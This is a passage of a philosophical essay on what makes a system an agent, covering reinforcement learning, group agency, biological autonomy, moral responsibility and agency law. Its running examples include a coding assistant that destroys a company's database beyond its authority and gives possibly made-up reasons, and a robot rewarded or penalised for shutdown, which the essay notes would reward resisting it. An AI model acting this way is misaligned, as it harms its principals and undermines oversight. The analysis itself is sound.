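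Dennett asked why the connection must come from learning when evolution or a designer could produce the same one. Butlin is not satisfied with the reply that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, and that reply does assume the point in dispute. He suggests another possible reply, that a learner is more independent because it relies less on what its makers knew.

Independence is a better reason, because it affects what the system does. If the pellets turned bitter, the bird would stop eating them, whereas a thermostat next to an oven would keep mismeasuring the room's temperature until somebody moved it. But this shows the value of a current ability to learn. Dretske's conditions concern the past, so a bird that could no longer learn would still meet them.

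Dretske's conditions also don't exclude every thermostat. A thermostat seems to meet all three if it records when the householder turns up the heat and, after two weeks, starts warming the house at half past six. One state of its clock correlates with her getting up, and the thermostat has learned to switch on in that state because of that correlation.

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept a similar conclusion about a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent, as long as people remember how limited it is. They think a motion-sensitive light switch, which responds to movement in a fixed way, has hardly any agency.

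### Whether training a neural network is enough

Engineers give a neural network examples or rewards, and a training procedure, rather than an engineer, adjusts its connections. This looks like what Dretske wanted, and Butlin argues that it often is. His example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet assigned each image a probability for every category. The procedure compared the result with the correct label and changed the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to make the right answer more likely. Over many images, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet came to occur with pictures of pandas and to produce the answer "panda". Training kept the link between the pattern and the answer because the pattern occurred with pandas.

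AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions. But Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since his *Explaining Behavior* discusses networks that learn.

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak to show that AlexNet is an agent, because AlexNet pursues no goal. Its function is to classify images, but a heart also has a function and isn't an agent. AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so AlexNet has no opportunity to do one thing for the sake of another.

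Reinforcement learning is different. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and finds itself in a new situation that depends partly on what it did. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each action *a* in each situation *s*, it keeps an estimate, *Q(s, a)*, of how much reward will follow in the long run. After each move it calculates an error:

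*R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)*

*R* is the reward the program has just received, *Q(s′, a′)* is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a number that makes later rewards count for less. If the error is positive, the program raises its estimate for the action it has just taken.

Suppose that opening a door in a game scores nothing but leads to a room where pressing a button scores 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates begin at zero, and *γ* is 0.9. The first time the program presses the button, the error is 10. If the program corrects its estimate by half the error, its estimate for pressing the button rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so its estimate for opening the door rises too, even though opening it still scores nothing. Credit for the reward passes back to the earlier steps, and the program comes to open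 the door because doing so leads to the button.

Butlin proposes that an agent is something whose behaviour comes from a process that includes learning. That process must be sensitive to how each output changes the situations that follow, in a way that tends to bring more reward over a whole episode. The thermostat that copies the householder's habits fails this test, much as AlexNet does. A thermostat that tried different schedules, with a reward for comfort and a penalty for using gas, might pass, since it could learn to burn gas early to provide warmth later.

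The initial training of a language model fails the test because the model predicts the next word in text that people have already written, and its prediction doesn't change that text. Butlin concluded in 2022 that models trained only in this way are not agents, even when someone uses them to write long passages one word at a time.

Developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, using people's judgements of the model's answers. Butlin's test is hard to apply there because the result depends on whether the output is the whole answer, in which case nothing in the episode comes after it, or each word, in which case early words affect what later ones can achieve. The coding assistant is an easier case if its developers rewarded it for completing whole tasks, since reading an error log then brings no reward in itself and is worth doing only because it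 helps with a later step.

Butlin accepts an odd consequence of this emphasis on history. Suppose engineers record everything a reinforcement learner does and train a second network to copy it, as AlexNet learned to copy labels. The two programs could behave identically, but only the first would be an agent. A reinforcement learner also remains an agent after its engineers freeze it so it can no longer learn. Anyone applying Butlin's test to a product would need its training records, because watching it run would not be enough.

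In one sense, even DQN's goal is not its own. The program learned how to win, but its engineers chose the score as its reward. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and that the systems are free mainly in how they reach those goals. Humans and other animals, by contrast, also revise their final goals.

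Some philosophers think a system can have desires even if its rewards are built in. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* describes the reward theory of desire, on which a basic desire is a state of a reward-based learning system. For example, when a dancer steps correctly, his partner smiles, and her smile strengthens the connection that produced the step, making him more likely to repeat it. He didn't choose to find smiles rewarding, but we would still call the wish to please her his own.

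### Whether a reason must be one the system can reflect on

DQN learns which actions tend to bring reward, but it does not predict their results. Other reinforcement learning systems use a model of their environment to look ahead. A game-playing program, for example, might work through an opponent's likely replies before choosing a move. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) claims that such programs have a form of agency that can reasonably be called acting for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of a move, given their goal, and choose the move on that basis.

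Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks this view is too generous. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain calculates the likely results of different muscle commands. She cannot notice or assess those calculations, and they are not her reasons for reaching, as they would be if looking ahead were enough. Dung therefore requires that the reasons belong to the whole system.

He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can recognise its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them. He adopts a definition of belief that was designed for comparing species. It requires information that is separate enough from the system's motives to serve different ones, has some structure, and changes with new evidence. The two-rule thermostat fails this test because its reading of "too cold" can only turn on the heat, whereas a coding assistant could use a database's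 location to repair the database, copy it or leave it alone.

Dung claims that beliefs and reflection together are enough for agency, but doesn't claim that reflection is necessary. This caution is sensible, because requiring reflection would exclude toddlers and most animals. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a similar capacity, caring about which of one's desires one acts on, to distinguish persons from other agents. Reflection seems better suited to that purpose than to deciding whether something is an agent at all.

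Acting for reasons is one of Dung's five dimensions of agency, along with goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning. A system can be high on one and low on another. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, reasons as well as anybody but has little efficacy because she needs other people to carry out her decisions. A chatbot without tools also has little efficacy, and it lacks autonomy because it does nothing until somebody prompts it. Dung's examples of agents that act for reasons are humans and perhaps intelligent animals. He thinks some current or near-future AI systems that plan with a model could conceivably have beliefs.

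### List's argument from explanation

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a different way to tell whether a system is an intentional agent. He starts from Dennett's intentional stance but thinks Dennett makes agency depend too much on the observer. List treats the success of intentional explanations, which cite beliefs and desires, as evidence of agency rather than its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself.

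The evidence counts only if describing the system as an agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives do. A thermostat fails this test because, although one can say that it "chooses" to turn on the heating, the mechanical explanation is complete and simpler. List says the same of a chess computer that applies a fixed rule to each position. For human beings, an intentional explanation is often the only practical one. No one could explain how a country voted by describing neurons, for example. List argues that if an AI system is so complex that only an intentional explanation is practical, it should be treated as an agent too.

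Complexity cannot be sufficient for agency, though. The weather is very hard to explain from the movements of its molecules, but attributing desires to a storm doesn't help. The intentional explanation also has to succeed. Another problem is that the result of List's test can change as research progresses. If engineers learned to explain a language model's behaviour fully in terms of its circuits, they would have less need to mention its beliefs, although the model would be the same as before. List can answer that only the evidence for its agency would have changed. But then the present need for intentional explanations might reflect how little people understand these systems, which would make it weak evidence of agency.

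For free will, List also requires that the system have alternatives to choose from and that its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. The second condition makes Davidson's demand for causes something people can check. For example, when List raises his arm at a meeting because he intends to vote yes, his intention makes the difference. He would not have raised his arm without it, and with the same intention he still would have in slightly different circumstances. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, also connects agency with choice, arguing that AI researchers should reserve the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to".

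List thinks a computer that follows a deterministic program can still make choices. A full description of the hardware may allow only one next step, while a description in terms of beliefs and goals leaves several open, and he thinks choice belongs to the second description. He also thinks AI systems that act only when prompted can be agents, and compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for a time. He doesn't claim to have shown that any particular system has free will. He thinks free will isn't enough for moral responsibility, which requires the capacity to think about right and wrong.

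### The objection that language models imitate reasons

When asked why it deleted the database, the coding assistant may reply that it believed the database was corrupt. Programmers have written many sentences like that, and a model trained on their text could produce one whatever actually caused the deletion. Emily Bender and colleagues made an influential version of this objection in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots", arguing that a model joins words according to how words have gone together in its training data. Models also give different answers when a question is reworded, which one would not expect if they held stable beliefs.

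List answers with an argument by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. Training rewards a model only for predicting words, but having an accurate picture of the world may be a good way to predict them. A model that had to continue many descriptions of journeys from Prague to Toronto would do better with something like a map. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for such a map and found that language models internally represent where places are and when events happened. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

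This is a good reply to the claim that a word predictor could not have beliefs, but it doesn't show that the assistant's stated reason was its actual reason. People also misreport their reasons. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Their mistake means that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a reason. But the shoppers were still agents, so a false explanation doesn't prove that there was no reason.

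Working out beliefs from behaviour is also difficult. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with dogs. An observer can fairly assume that a dog wants food, and so can infer from where it goes where it thinks the food is. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. The coding assistant may have wanted a working build and thought the database was the fault, or it may have wanted to finish quickly and thought nobody needed the records. The paper suggests studying systems that take actions, because an action can contradict what the system says. Researchers can also alter a model's written reasoning or its internal activity to find out whether its choices change, as in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026).

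People who accept all this still disagree about AI agents. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that on a wide range of philosophical theories, language models with a memory and plans can have beliefs and desires. Such a system stores its plans as English sentences and consults them before it acts, so it even meets some theories' requirement that thoughts have a language-like form.

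In the summary of a paper listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Butlin writes that it is not obvious that these systems are agents at all, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. If the assistant's notes contain the sentence "I want to fix the build by Friday", the model might use it as a goal, or it might continue the text as it would continue a story about a programmer. Only the sentence's effect on later choices could show whether the model is using it as a goal.

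*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds "no strong evidence" that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. One of its arguments is that a model's words could refer to real things without the model intending anything by them, just as a road sign points to a real town without intending anything.

### Companies as agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that a well-organised company is an agent in its own right. *Instrumental Robots* quotes their three conditions for agency: an agent has states that depict how things are, has states that specify how things should be, and can use both to intervene when the two don't match. The conditions don't mention a brain or a body. List and Pettit illustrate them with a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright, which shows how little they require. A thermostat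 appears to meet them too, although it wouldn't count as an agent under List's later work, because the mechanical explanation of it is good enough.

List and Pettit argue that a company's beliefs can't always be formed by adding together its members' beliefs. Suppose a company will buy a rival only if the price is fair and the company can afford it, and its three directors vote as follows.

| | Is the price fair? | Can the company afford it? | Should it buy? |
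|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but majority voting on each question produces the inconsistent view that both conditions are met and the company should not buy. The board can restore consistency by letting the votes on the first two questions decide the third, but then the company will buy the rival even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group views if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, treats the members equally, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. To act consistently, a company must therefore sometimes hold a view that most of its directors reject.

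A company can also be an agent without having a principal. It is usually the principal itself, because its employees act on its behalf and under its control. Its shareholders elect the directors but don't normally run the business. The philosopher Kendy Hess argues that companies act for reasons of their own and are not puppets of outside forces. If she is right, intentional agency in the acting sense requires neither a biological body nor somebody to act for. But a company thinks through people, so the example doesn't show that an agent could exist without any living beings.

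List and Pettit think that a group can be responsible for a choice if the choice matters morally, the group can understand and weigh the options, and it controls which one it takes. A company that sells a dangerous heater can meet all three conditions. Its board can discuss the evidence of danger and order a recall, and its staff can carry out the order. The company can also be held accountable in practice, since it has a registered name, records that a court can demand and money to pay compensation.

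These features come from the company's members and from the law, and intentional agency alone doesn't provide them. The program that pays for its own hosting might represent its bank balance, have the goal of staying online, and act to close the gap between the two. It would meet the same three conditions for agency as the company, but it has no board that could understand a complaint, and no court would know where to send one.

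## The view that an agent must have something to lose

Some philosophers and biologists think that an agent must have something to lose. On this view, a thermostat isn't an agent because it loses nothing if the house freezes, and a much more capable machine would still be a tool if it had nothing to lose. In the biological version of the view, organisms qualify because they have to act to stay in existence, while machines don't. In the moral version, people qualify because they can care about what they do and suffer for it. A bacterium meets the biological standard, since it can die, but it presumably cares about nothing and so wouldn't meet the moral one.

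### Jonas on need

Hans Jonas gave the biological version its best-known form in "Cybernetics and Purpose", a critique he first published in 1953. He argued that the target-seeking torpedo in the 1943 paper serves a purpose but has none of its own. The navy wants to sink a ship, but a hit is no better for the torpedo than a miss.

The cyberneticians saw the same loop in animals, because animals also sense and move. For Jonas, they had left out need, which connects the sensing to the moving. A fox chases a rabbit because it is hungry, and it gets hungry because its body uses up food by staying alive. A machine still exists when it is off, but an organism has to keep its body working to exist at all, so it has a reason to act that nobody gave it.

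Jonas's view suggests an answer to Dennett's argument about natural selection, because it doesn't depend on where a goal came from. Hunger is the fox's own because a fox that ignores it will starve. If a householder picks a bad setpoint, she gets cold, but the thermostat works as well as before.

### Three conditions, applied to the thermostat

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this line of thought into three conditions that scientists could apply to a particular system.

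The first condition is individuality, which means that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A lamp, a pen and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell produces the membrane that encloses it. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an observer had to draw every boundary, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on for ever. This shows that some things must define themselves, but not that every agent must, because people, who define themselves, could draw a robot's boundary.

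The second condition, asymmetry, is that the agent must be the source of its activity. It is hard to say what this means. An agent might be whatever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. It might be whatever has the greater statistical influence on what happens next, but a diver and someone who slips off a cliff fall in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the agent sometimes change the terms of its interaction with the environment. They write this as three equations:

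*dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)*

*dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)*

*Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S)*

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* is the state of the environment. In the first two equations, each changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions *Q*. The third equation breaks this symmetry between agent and environment, because during some interval *T* the agent's own state changes *p*, which is part of *Q*. The diver's legs push her off the rock, and after that gravity and the air determine her motion. The dive can be her action even if she doesn't control the fall.

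The third condition is normativity, which means that what the system does can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they have no aim, so they are not actions.

The first three rows of the table give the paper's own verdicts. The last applies its conditions to the thermostat.

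| | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | No | In form only | No | No |

The thermostat has a case that holds its parts together, but it doesn't make or repair the case. It is also unclear what counts as part of the thermostat. The system had to include the heater and its fuel to meet the 1943 definition of purpose. Whoever described the system chose to draw the boundary there, whereas a biologist can't choose where a bacterium ends.

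The thermostat does better on asymmetry. When its switch closes, current reaches the heater and the house responds differently to the weather, which looks like a change in *p*. But Barandiaran and colleagues also say that an agent must act as a whole, which a thermostat can't do if it isn't an individual. They admit that the person building the model often decides whether something counts as changing a condition or as one more variable.

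The thermostat clearly fails the normativity condition. Keeping a room at 20°C counts as success because the householder wants that temperature. The same device could keep a greenhouse at 30°C equally well, and missing either target would not harm it.

Barandiaran and colleagues combine the conditions into one definition. An agent is a network of processes that would run down without one another, and it regulates its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep the network going. A candle flame meets part of this definition, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. But the flame doesn't change its behavior when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium changes how it swims when food becomes scarce. The star that was a problem for the 1943 definition carries its own fuel, so it does not need to regulate what it gets from its surroundings.

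This view has an advantage over those that rely on feedback or complexity, because it distinguishes a bacterium from a thermostat without claiming that the bacterium has a mind. It also allows machines to be agents, since Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is enough for agency but isn't necessary. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, up to human autonomy.

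### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger is much less hopeful about machines. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he recommends dropping the term "AI agent" and saying "algorithm" instead.

Jaeger's argument begins with how a cell makes itself. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. Proteins in the membrane maintain that chemistry by controlling what passes in and out, and the membrane and its proteins are themselves products of metabolism. Each process makes the others possible. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-making, and he thinks it gives every organism the goal of staying alive.

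A program has no such goal, according to Jaeger, because people supply its objective, its data and the computer it runs on. People chose even a language model's abstract objective of completing phrases. A program also spends no energy on persisting. Its owner can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it works. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm either acts on behalf of a real agent or doesn't act at all. In effect, he allows software to be an agent only in the representative sense.

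Jaeger would not count the program as an agent even if it were put in a robot. A cell makes the structures with which it senses and moves, but engineers have to fit a robot's cameras and motors and write the rules that connect them to the software. He also thinks that simulating self-making would not be enough. He grants that programs can imitate much of the process, but he relies on a contested mathematical argument by the biologist Robert Rosen that any simulation of it must leave something out. A simulated cell would also run on a computer that it had not made. Jaeger expects that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

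Jaeger also makes a less convincing claim about what algorithms can do. He argues that organisms live in what he calls a large world, where they must work out for themselves which problems matter, while algorithms operate in a small world where every problem is well defined, so they cannot cope with vague ones. But "fix the failing build" is a vague instruction, and a coding assistant has to find the few relevant files among thousands. Jaeger could reply that the instruction and the files are all formal data, so the problem was well defined after all. In that case, it is hard to see what a program could do that would count against his claim. His argument about agency doesn't need the claim, because a program could be better than people at every task and still have nothing to lose.

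### Caring and being held responsible

The philosopher John Haugeland, writing about language in 1979, complained that computers "don't give a damn". To follow an ordinary story, a reader has to see why an insult hurts or why a character feels ashamed, and Haugeland thought that only someone who cares about who she is can really understand such things. Language models can now explain a character's shame quite well, which weakens his view as a prediction about performance but doesn't show that a computer cares about anything.

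In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) explain why caring matters when people hold one another responsible. They start from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's account of reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment, indignation and gratitude that people have in response to how others treat them. They think the main purpose of blame is to make people more responsible in future. They compare being responsible to mountain biking, a skill that takes constant practice, and contrast it with being lactose intolerant, which takes no effort.

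Blame can teach this skill because it can hurt. Someone who injures a friend may feel guilty and may lose the friendship, so each is vulnerable to what the other does. According to Vallor and Vierkant, holding someone responsible depends on both people recognising this. The software and hardware of an autonomous system feel no shame and cannot respond to anyone's indignation.

Vallor and Vierkant illustrate the difference with a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled. In one case, a clinician made the diagnosis in person. She may have no idea why she got it wrong, but the patient can confront her, and her reputation, income and confidence are at risk. In the other, the patient uploaded test results and an autonomous system returned the diagnosis, while a medical professional checked only occasional samples of the system's work. The important difference is that nobody in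 the second case is exposed to the patient as the clinician was. Lack of knowledge doesn't separate the two cases, because the clinician may not be able to explain her mistake either. Vallor and Vierkant worry less that the software is invulnerable than that large organisations shield the people behind it from those they harm.

The philosopher Dane Gogoshin argues that a machine that reliably follows moral norms can be a responsible agent. Vallor and Vierkant reply that responsibility requires understanding the reasons for a correction. Steering an asteroid away from the Earth, for example, wouldn't make the asteroid responsible. The comparison is a little unfair to language models, which, unlike an asteroid, can apply a correction to cases that nobody mentioned. But an engineer who retrains a model because it gave dangerous advice is still repairing it, and she would gain nothing by being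 angry with it.

Companies are a harder case for the vulnerability condition, because people hold them responsible even though a company feels nothing. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites List's view that AI systems might be responsible in the same way as organisations. But a company has directors who can feel ashamed or lose their jobs. Vallor and Vierkant also doubt that a corporate fine satisfies victims when no individual takes the blame. The comparison would support holding an AI system responsible only if the system, or somebody within the organisation running it, were vulnerable in a similar way.

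None of this shows that machines don't act. Vallor and Vierkant themselves define an autonomous system as one that can "take actions with little or no human supervision". They deny that such a system can be a moral agent, which is a narrower claim than Jaeger's.

### O'Reilly's case for "tool"

In *Jet Planes for the Mind* (2025), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly draws a broader conclusion from the lack of a stake. He was responding to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had said that spreadsheets and web browsers are tools because people use them, but that AI systems are workers because they use tools themselves.

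O'Reilly's counterexample is Amazon's website, which searches a catalogue, calls one program to calculate tax and another to take payment, and sends instructions to warehouse robots and delivery drivers. If using tools makes something a worker, complex software was already a worker before language models. O'Reilly himself called such programs workers in 2016. He now prefers "tool" for AI because a person still has to want something done, start the system and judge the result. He also thinks the word affects behaviour, because managers who see AI as a worker will use it to replace staff, while managers who see it as a tool will encourage staff to try harder problems. This may be a good reason to prefer "tool", but it isn't evidence that AI systems lack agency.

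O'Reilly then gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, a draft of his article and asked it whether it was a worker or a tool. Claude's output described a system that never starts anything, has no purposes that continue between conversations, and finds no preferences of its own. It contrasted this with a human worker, who has a livelihood, relationships and pride at stake, and added, "I don't have skin in the game." O'Reilly was impressed by "a tool that knows it's a tool".

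The output is weak evidence about what Claude is. O'Reilly had just shown Claude an article arguing for the answer he got, and Claude had learned from human writing, in which the idea that computers want nothing is very common. Vallor and Vierkant note that language models often make up explanations when asked about their mistakes. The output also included a statement that Claude could not tell whether it had no preferences or had no access to them. In 2022, Google's LaMDA model produced the opposite kind of statement in a conversation with an engineer, that it was afraid of being turned off. Anyone who dismisses LaMDA's statement as imitation should be equally cautious about Claude's.

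Claude's developers can check some of the claims without asking it, because they know whether it runs without a prompt and what it stores between conversations. But these facts depend on how a company has set up the product. The program that wakes on a timer and reads its old notes could use the same model, and it would start work by itself and continue its projects from one run to the next. Those abilities would not settle whether it had something to lose.

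### Trying to engineer a stake

The simplest way to give a system something to lose would be to penalise it for being shut down. Suppose a delivery robot receives 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 100 if somebody switches it off. A short cut would let it deliver the parcel but carries a 5% risk of a shutdown afterwards. The short cut is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 5 points, so the robot takes it. If the risk rises to 20%, the value falls to −10 and the robot stays where it is, which an onlooker might mistake for fear.

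If an engineer changes the penalty to a bonus of 100 points, the short cut at a 20% risk is worth 10 + 0.2 × 100, or 30 points, and the robot will seek ways to be switched off. Being off is the same condition as before, and it was bad for the robot only in the sense that the engineer had given it a negative score. By contrast, a drug that removed a woman's fear of death would not change what death would do to her. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the robot as an agent because they exclude systems that merely optimise a function that someone else has fixed. Engineers also have a good practical reason not to add the penalty, since it would reward a machine for resisting people who try to turn it off.

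A budget comes closer to a real stake. If the program that pays for its own hosting made a series of bad decisions, it would run out of money and stop, without anyone having to penalize it. Its actions help to keep it running, which is part of what Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent. Jaeger would object that anyone with a copy could restart it, but bacteria aren't tools just because laboratories can freeze them and revive them years later.

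A better objection is that the program does nothing to keep its own files in existence. When it stops, the files stay on a disk that the hosting company maintains, whereas a bacterium that stops working at room temperature falls apart. A defender could answer that the agent is the running process, which ends when the money runs out, and that the files are only a record of it. Both descriptions seem reasonable, but if people have to choose where the program begins and ends, it fails Barandiaran and colleagues' individuality condition, just as the thermostat does.

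A robot that returns to its charger also looks after itself to some extent, but if it doesn't make it back, it sits undamaged until somebody charges it. A robot that had to replace its own worn parts before they failed would have more to lose. Jaeger asks for a system that builds its own hardware to suit its own goals. This is harder still, and he thinks it would need a new kind of computer and much more flexible materials.

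Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that habits could also give a system something to lose. If a robot's internal connections weakened without use, and its pattern of wandering kept using the connections that produced it, the pattern would last only as long as the robot kept wandering. The robot would then have a way of behaving to lose, even if its body was never in danger. Such a robot seems feasible with ordinary engineering, but counting it as an agent may make agency too easy to achieve. A smoking habit also keeps itself going, even though it harms the smoker, and few people would call the habit a second agent inside her. Barandiaran and colleagues allow self-maintaining systems to overlap in the same material, so it isn't obvious how they would avoid counting the habit as an agent.

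### Whether a stake explains agency or moral status

A judge must have nothing to gain or lose from the case she decides. If she owns shares in a company involved, she has to step aside. Yet her ruling is a clear example of an action, and we can explain it by citing the evidence and the law, without mentioning her interests.

Defenders of the view can reply that the judge has plenty to lose in the rest of her life. Perhaps she understands what an eviction means to a family only because she could lose a home herself. This is a fair point, but it changes the claim. Having something to lose becomes a condition for understanding what is at issue, as it was for Haugeland, and someone can act without understanding it well.

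The coding assistant's deletion of the database is similar. The assistant lost nothing by deleting the company's records. An engineer would explain the deletion by looking at the error message, how the model interpreted it and the command it issued. A stake might have made the assistant hesitate first, as a human programmer who could lose her job probably would have. But the developers could also have made it stop and ask before deleting anything, without giving it a stake.

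Having something to lose matters more directly to moral status, meaning whether something deserves consideration for its own sake, than to agency. If nothing can be good or bad for a thermostat, nobody can wrong it. Much of Claude's output was about moral status. It went from having nothing to lose to the point that humans can be harmed and need protection, which bears on how to treat people and tools but not on which of them can act. The kitten in Barandiaran and colleagues' table has a stake in being warm, but its mother does all the acting. A patient under anaesthetic has a great deal to lose and does nothing. A reader commenting on O'Reilly's newsletter usefully distinguished current systems' ability to plan, choose tools and adapt in the middle of a task from accountability, which the reader said depends on volition and stakes.

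The biological version has a better reply than the moral one. An action can go wrong, and Barandiaran and colleagues would ask for whom. A bacterium that swims towards poison fails by a standard that its own survival sets, whereas deleting the database was a mistake only because the company wanted its records. This is a real difference between bacteria and software, but it is less clearly a difference in agency, because people also act by standards they don't share. A bored employee who files a form in the wrong place has made a mistake by her employer's standard, even if she doesn't care where the form goes, and filing it was still something she did.

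### Agents that don't mind what happens to them

If an agent must have something to lose, someone who stopped caring about her own fate should stop being an agent. But people in that position often go on acting. A woman with days to live may spend them sorting out her papers so her children won't have to. A soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save strangers.

Jaeger says of such cases, in a footnote, that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so to benefit offspring, relatives or others of their species, as evolutionary theory would predict. He treats human suicide as a rare exception, in which a person has to overcome a strong survival instinct. This may explain how creatures that want to live became able to give up their lives. It doesn't explain why the soldier's act is his own, since by then he is no longer trying to stay alive.

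Barandiaran and colleagues can reply more easily, because they say that the threat an agent responds to need not be a threat to its survival. It can be an imbalance that involves the whole system, and the norms can come from a person's habits or culture. On this reading, the dying woman does have something to lose, because she could fail to finish her papers and she would mind.

That view is more plausible, since a person who cared about nothing probably would stop doing things. But it makes the biological argument less useful against machines. The woman's papers matter to her because she loves her children, and her metabolism is relevant only because it keeps her alive long enough to finish. If caring about something outside oneself is enough for agency, a program would have to care how its work turned out, but it would not have to make its own hardware or worry about its bank balance. There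 is no agreed way to test whether a program cares.

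## The view that an agent acts for a principal who can answer for it

On the fourth view of agency, an agent is something that acts for a principal who can answer for what it does. One can find out whom a program works for without knowing whether it cares about its work. People who hold this view start from the representative sense of "agent" and borrow much of their reasoning from lawyers, who have long had to decide what happens when one person acts through another.

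### Agency in American law

Most American agency law comes from judges' decisions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets it out as rules, which strongly influence courts but don't bind them. Agency requires that both sides consent and that the agent act on the principal's behalf and under her control.

Suppose a collector can't attend an auction, so she asks a friend to bid for a painting, and he agrees. The friend is her agent because both have consented, he is bidding for her, and she can set a maximum price or call off the bidding. This is true even if he is only doing her a favour. A dealer who buys the painting hoping to sell it to her later is not her agent, because he is buying for himself.

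Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes an agent as having the power to affect the principal's legal relations. If a friend bids on a collector's behalf at an auction and wins, the collector owes the auction house the money.

The extent of this power depends on the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority to do something if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to do it. Actual authority therefore covers many steps that the principal never mentions. Open Casebook, a site for free legal textbooks, gives the example of a man who agrees to repair a friend's brakes. He doesn't need express permission to turn a socket wrench anticlockwise, but the request doesn't authorize him to open a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

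Desai and Riedl give a less obvious case. An employer tells her assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He pays $150 for a courier when two other services would have cost $100 and $75. He probably has authority to spend that much, because the job is urgent and she set no limit.

By this standard, a human programmer who deleted a database while fixing a build would have exceeded her authority. She could reasonably believe that her employer wanted her to edit files and rerun the build, but not that it wanted her to destroy its records, even if nobody had told her not to.

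Apparent authority protects outsiders. If a shop dismisses its buyer without telling its suppliers, and she then orders a hundred chairs from one of them, the shop may still have to pay. She no longer has actual authority, but the shop's earlier conduct gave the supplier good reason to believe she still had it.

The agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, so she may not take secret commissions, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for her own purposes. She must also work with reasonable care, pass on relevant information, follow lawful instructions and stay within her authority. In return, the principal must reimburse her for the costs she incurs in doing the job.

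### Why a program is not an agent in law

A comment in the Restatement, quoted in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, states that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an ...". Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", as animals and inanimate objects can be. If a shopkeeper's program orders stock, the shopkeeper has ordered it, just as if she had filled in a form.

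The reason is that a principal and an agent must both be persons, meaning anything that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. A company qualifies although it has no body. The notes to the comment quote the philosopher Charles Taylor's remark that a cat stalking a bird has a purpose of its own, but having a purpose doesn't make the cat a person in this sense. So a program could be clever, pursue goals, and even have beliefs and reasons, without being an agent in law.

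The comment describes programs "at present", which leaves room for change. Powell thinks it was aimed only at automated programs that follow fixed rules. He argues that the law should grant personhood to autonomous systems, which can respond to events nobody anticipated. He may be right that the comment's examples are out of date, but autonomy alone doesn't enable anything to pay a debt or appear in court. Legislators would have to give a program those capacities, as they did for companies, and could do so as easily for a simple program as for a sophisticated one.

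### When the agent's interests and information differ

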